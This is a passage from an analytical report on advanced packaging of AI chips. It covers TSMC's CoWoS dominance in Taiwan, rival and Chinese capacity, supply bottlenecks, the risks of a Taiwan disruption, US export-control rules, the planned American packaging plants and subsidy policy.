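An October 2026 deal splits the process further. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will make silicon interposers for TSMC in New York under a five-year, $2 billion agreement, with production starting to ramp up in the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). Future counts may therefore credit the United States with a share of CoWoS, but the agreement covers only the interposers, to which the processor and memory must still be attached.

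### Memory, Intel and China

Each HBM stack is already a package of sorts when it reaches the CoWoS line. The memory maker thins the memory dies, connects them with through-silicon vias and stacks them on a base die that handles communication with the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung do most of their stacking in South Korea, and Micron, the third supplier, does much of its stacking in Taiwan. The CoWoS estimates exclude this work, so Taiwan's 80 to 90 percent is a share of only the last stage of packaging. A long stoppage in South Korea would leave many of Taiwan's lines without memory to attach.

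That dependence is growing as packages get larger. Commercial Times reported that AI processors were moving from six HBM stacks to eight at the end of 2025. TSMC's planned 14-reticle package, due in 2028 or 2029, would hold about 20 stacks.

The main rival to CoWoS is Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, under the dies' edges. The bridges supply dense wiring only where it is needed, so EMIB does not use a full-size interposer. CoWoS-L has similar bridges but puts them in an interposer. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is offering a newer version, EMIB-T, for the custom AI chips of companies such as Google and Amazon. Asked about EMIB in July 2026, TSMC's Wei replied that CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners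 ramp expansion*).

Intel does EMIB work at Rio Rancho, New Mexico, among other sites, so a chip that switched from CoWoS to EMIB could be packaged outside Taiwan. The effect on country shares is hard to estimate. One wafer yields far more small EMIB bridges than full-size interposers, so counting both technologies in wafers per month would make Intel's output look much too small. Packages per month would be a fairer unit, but Intel doesn't publish that number.

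China is building its own version of CoWoS for domestic AI chips. DIGITIMES names SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging firm, as a supplier to Huawei and lists it with TSMC and Amkor among the companies adding capacity. JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics are larger Chinese packaging firms with advanced lines, but most of the chips they package are not for AI, so their size is a poor guide to China's capacity to package AI chips.

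The DIGITIMES forecast gives a rough upper limit for China's capacity. It put CoWoS-like capacity in 2026 at 28 percent of 1.313 million wafers a year, or about 31,000 a month, split among SJ Semiconductor, Amkor, ASE and others. If Chinese firms had a third of that, their roughly 10,000 wafers a month would lower Taiwan's share by about four percentage points. The forecast is more than a year old and was far too low for TSMC, so it may also be too low for China. Leaving out Chinese capacity hardly matters to American or European buyers, because Chinese firms are building it mainly for Huawei and other Chinese designers.

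## What does the small US share mean for AI chips, and how fast could it grow?

TSMC's factory near Phoenix now makes the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in volume, but all of them go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are all there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, so a die from Arizona travels about 7,000 miles to be packaged with its memory. The article dates from mid-2026, but this should still be true in December, because no American plant that could take over the packaging will start production before 2028.

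TSMC sends all the chips it makes in the US to Taiwan for packaging, though some could in principle be packaged elsewhere. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation graphics chip, doesn't need CoWoS, according to I-Connect007, and many firms can package chips of that kind. Most of those firms are also in Asia. The main exception is Intel, which packages some of its own processors in New Mexico.

Chip traffic across the Pacific will probably grow before it shrinks. TSMC's second Arizona fab will start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, some months before any packaging plant opens nearby. Nvidia's plan to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States doesn't change this, because most of that value comes from assembling servers, and the new server plants in Texas will receive processors that TSMC has packaged in Taiwan.

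### What the detour costs

The trip itself is cheap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the price of a 4 nm wafer at about $18,500, so a box of 25 is worth over $460,000. Such a box weighs around 10 kilograms, so even at $20 a kilogram, air freight would cost about $200, less than 0.05 percent of the wafers' value.

Flying wafers to Taiwan for packaging also adds little delay. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters the CoWoS line about eight weeks before it is sold, and the flight adds only days. When TSMC and Amkor first agreed to work together in Arizona, in October 2024, they said that having the two plants close together would shorten production times, but the saving will be small. The better reason to package in Arizona is that wafers made in the US currently have nowhere else to go if packaging in Taiwan is disrupted.

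### Does packaging limit the supply of AI chips?

An American packaging plant would add to the world's supply of AI chips if packaging is the bottleneck, but otherwise it would only move work from one country to another.

Epoch AI tested this for 2025 by estimating the share of each scarce input that went to the four largest AI chip designers. It inferred sales of each chip from company revenue and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then calculated how many logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and dollars' worth of HBM those chips needed, allowing for defects and for the weeks between manufacture and sale, and divided each total by world supply. Because most of these quantities are uncertain, it ran the calculation many times with values drawn from a plausible range for each, and reported the median.

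The four designers accounted for over 90 percent of both CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concludes that CoWoS and HBM were the main bottlenecks.

The evidence is stronger for CoWoS than for HBM. Epoch AI measured CoWoS supply as capacity, so a figure above 90 percent means that the lines were nearly full. It measured HBM supply as sales, and AI chip designers would account for most of those even in a glut, because hardly anyone else buys HBM. The 12 percent for logic means that, even if TSMC had no spare wafers, AI chip designers could get more by outbidding phone makers, which they could not do for CoWoS.

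In 2026 it is less clear which input most limits the supply of AI chips. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a JPMorgan analyst said that customers were calling wafers the biggest constraint. TSMC's C.C. Wei didn't dispute this, and later said that advanced packaging was also very tight. In July, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival EMIB process, since chips that Intel packages can still contain a TSMC die. Memory also seems to be short, judging by the 86 percent gross margin that Wei joked about envying.

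CoWoS was therefore probably the scarcest input in 2025, and in 2026 it is one of several scarce inputs. Wafers are likely to stay scarce longer than CoWoS. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, whereas packaging equipment arrives in under a year. TSMC is now adding four 3 nm fabs, although it doesn't normally expand a process once it reaches its planned capacity.

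### If Taiwan's plants stopped

A blockade of Taiwan or a severe earthquake there could stop the output of most AI chips even while American fabs kept running. Until at least 2028, this applies to any chip that needs CoWoS. Stocks would not last long. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia sells its finished and nearly finished inventory within about a quarter, and some of the nearly finished chips would be stuck on Taiwanese production lines.

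A single earthquake would be unlikely to disable all of TSMC's packaging plants for long, because they are in several cities between Taoyuan and Tainan. A blockade would affect every plant at once and cut off fuel. In April 2026, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC reassured investors that Taiwan's government had secured liquefied natural gas through at least the end of May, about six weeks away.

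American packaging would do little on its own, however, because most of the wafers would be missing too. It would help more as American wafer output grows. TSMC has said that Arizona will eventually have around 30 percent of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips, according to an exchange on its January call (TSMC, 2026). Until then, a packaging plant in Arizona would protect a fairly small part of the supply. It might not fully protect even that, because TSMC also makes base dies for HBM, and a shortage of those could hold up memory stacks from South Korea.

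### China's leverage over ordinary chips

China has about 30 percent of the world's packaging floor area but packages hardly any AI chips for Western companies. Its leverage is over the supply of cheap parts for cars, appliances and industrial machines.

China used its leverage over chip packaging in October 2025, when it blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. The Dutch government had just taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China. The parts are simple transistors and diodes that sell for cents, yet carmakers soon ran short and some cut production. Other suppliers make similar parts, but carmakers have to test a replacement before using it, which can take months.

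AI companies are exposed to this kind of pressure, because a server also contains hundreds of power and control chips. But buyers of AI servers can pay far more than carmakers to secure a few cheap parts, so China's large share of conventional packaging is a minor problem for AI, although it is a serious one for manufacturing in general.

### Packaging and export controls

Packaging is also a useful stage for checking who is buying AI chips. The packaging firm sees how many dies and how much memory go into the finished product, while the foundry sees only the die it makes. This extra information matters because a front company can order a die under false pretences. In 2024, analysts found that a Huawei AI processor contained dies TSMC had made for a different Chinese customer.

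In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a rule that gave packaging firms a formal role. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI processor, unless the US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer. For other designers' chips, the foundry can set the presumption aside only if it or an OSAT on an approved list packages the chip and confirms that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A foundry that uses this exemption by packaging the chip itself must do so outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

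The Commerce Department abandoned a broader rule on AI chip exports in May 2025, but left this one in force.

The rule closes a gap for dies made by TSMC and other foundries that comply with American law. It does nothing about dies that are made by a Chinese foundry and packaged by a Chinese firm, an arrangement Huawei increasingly has to use. For those chips, the US has to rely on its controls on equipment and HBM. The rule also doesn't depend on the American share of packaging capacity. The government can approve or refuse a packaging firm wherever its plants are, so building more plants in Arizona would add little to this kind of control.

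### The American projects

Five projects account for most of the advanced packaging that companies have built or proposed in the United States for AI chips and their memory.

| Owner and site | Technology | Investment | Planned start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Part of $265 billion for the whole site | Before 2029 | Applying for permits in January 2026 |
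| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Advanced packaging and test, including work for TSMC | $12 billion | Early 2028 | First phase under construction |
| Intel, Rio Rancho, New Mexico | Foveros 3D stacking and EMIB | $3.5 billion | 2024 | Operating |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging | $3.87 billion | Second half of 2028 | Early construction work began in April 2026 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2.5D packaging and HBM | No separate figure | None | Absent from the final CHIPS Act award in December 2024 |

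TSMC's own plant has the least certain timeline. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (December 2025) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC would save time by building on land reserved for its sixth Arizona fab, and could start installing equipment by the end of 2027. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans for at least four more fabrication and packaging plants, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule.

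Amkor's plant will probably come first. In June 2026 Amkor (2026) announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from it in Arizona. The announcement doesn't commit TSMC to any volume, but demand still looks strong. Amkor said in September that customer commitments had already exceeded the 33,000 square metres of cleanroom in its first phase. Amkor will add another 60,000 square metres, starting construction in late 2027 and finishing by the end of 2029. Not all of this capacity will be for AI chips. The lead customers are Apple and Nvidia, and the 2024 agreement with TSMC covered InFO, a process used for phone processors, as well as CoWoS.

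Amkor's whole campus would add less than two percentage points to the American share of packaging floor area, even if nobody else built anything. It would have 93,000 square metres, and the world already has more than 5 million. It will cost seven and a half times as much as Amkor's plant in Vietnam, which has twice the space.

A better yardstick is how much CoWoS capacity it would take to package American wafers at home. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that AI chips need about 1.3 CoWoS wafers for every wafer of processor dies:

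$$\frac{0.9 \times 600{,}000}{0.12 \times 3{,}350{,}000} \approx 1.3$$

A fab that made 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips would therefore need roughly 27,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity. That is nearly twice TSMC's total at the end of 2023, but about a tenth of the 260,000 forecast for TSMC in 2028. TSMC has added that much capacity in a little over a year in Taiwan, where it had trained staff and suppliers close by. That much capacity in Arizona before 2030 would be surprising.

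Intel could raise the US share sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its TPU AI chips in 2028. To package that many with CoWoS, TSMC would need at least 10,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, or 4 to 6 percent of its forecast capacity. This assumes 15 to 26 packages per wafer, the most that fit at current large package sizes. But Intel also has packaging plants in Asia, so some of those chips may not count towards the US share.

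### Should the United States pay for more?

John VerWey's 2022 CSET paper, *Re-Shoring Advanced Semiconductor Packaging*, argues that the US government should subsidise advanced packaging alongside new fabs. The CHIPS Act allowed spending on packaging but didn't require it, and VerWey wanted officials to favour fab proposals that included a packaging plant on the same site. A 2024 report by BCG and SIA treats the United States as too expensive for most packaging and instead favours spreading the work among nearby countries with lower wages.

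VerWey is mainly concerned with advanced packaging, while BCG and SIA consider the whole industry, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Cost is a weak objection to packaging AI chips in the US. At $10,000 a wafer and 15 packages per wafer, CoWoS costs roughly $700 for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If the work cost twice as much in Arizona, the extra $700 would be a small fraction of the chip's price. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin of about 66 percent by three or four percentage points over the next few years, which it can easily afford.

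For a ten-cent transistor, the same reasoning supports BCG and SIA. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposes subsidising automation, which would reduce the wage gap. But a company can install the same machines in Malaysia, where it will usually pay less for the building and the remaining workers. Automation is unlikely to bring most of the industry back to the US, though it might bring back some packaging for defence or medical devices, whose buyers will pay extra for an American source.

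VerWey also recommends support for the materials that packaging plants need. AI chips sit on substrates insulated with a film called ABF. These substrates are made mostly in Japan and Taiwan, and none of the five projects in the table makes them. SK hynix's plant in Indiana will stack memory dies but not make them, so it will have to import them from South Korea. An AI chip packaged in Arizona in 2029 will probably still contain several parts that only Asian factories make.

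Most of the public money now comes through a tax credit. Amkor has about $400 million in CHIPS Act grants, or 3 percent of its planned spending, while the credit covers 35 percent of eligible investment. To qualify, a company has to begin construction by 31 December 2026. Amkor's first phase meets that deadline, but its second won't start until late 2027 and may not qualify unless the tax authorities treat the two phases as one project. The second phase adds about $5 billion to the budget, so the credit on it could be worth up to $1.75 billion. TSMC's packaging plant faces the same deadline.

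Tariffs have so far done less to encourage American packaging. In January 2026, the Trump administration put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted imports for data centres in the United States. As long as such an exemption applies, the largest American buyers can have their chips packaged in Taiwan without paying the tariff.
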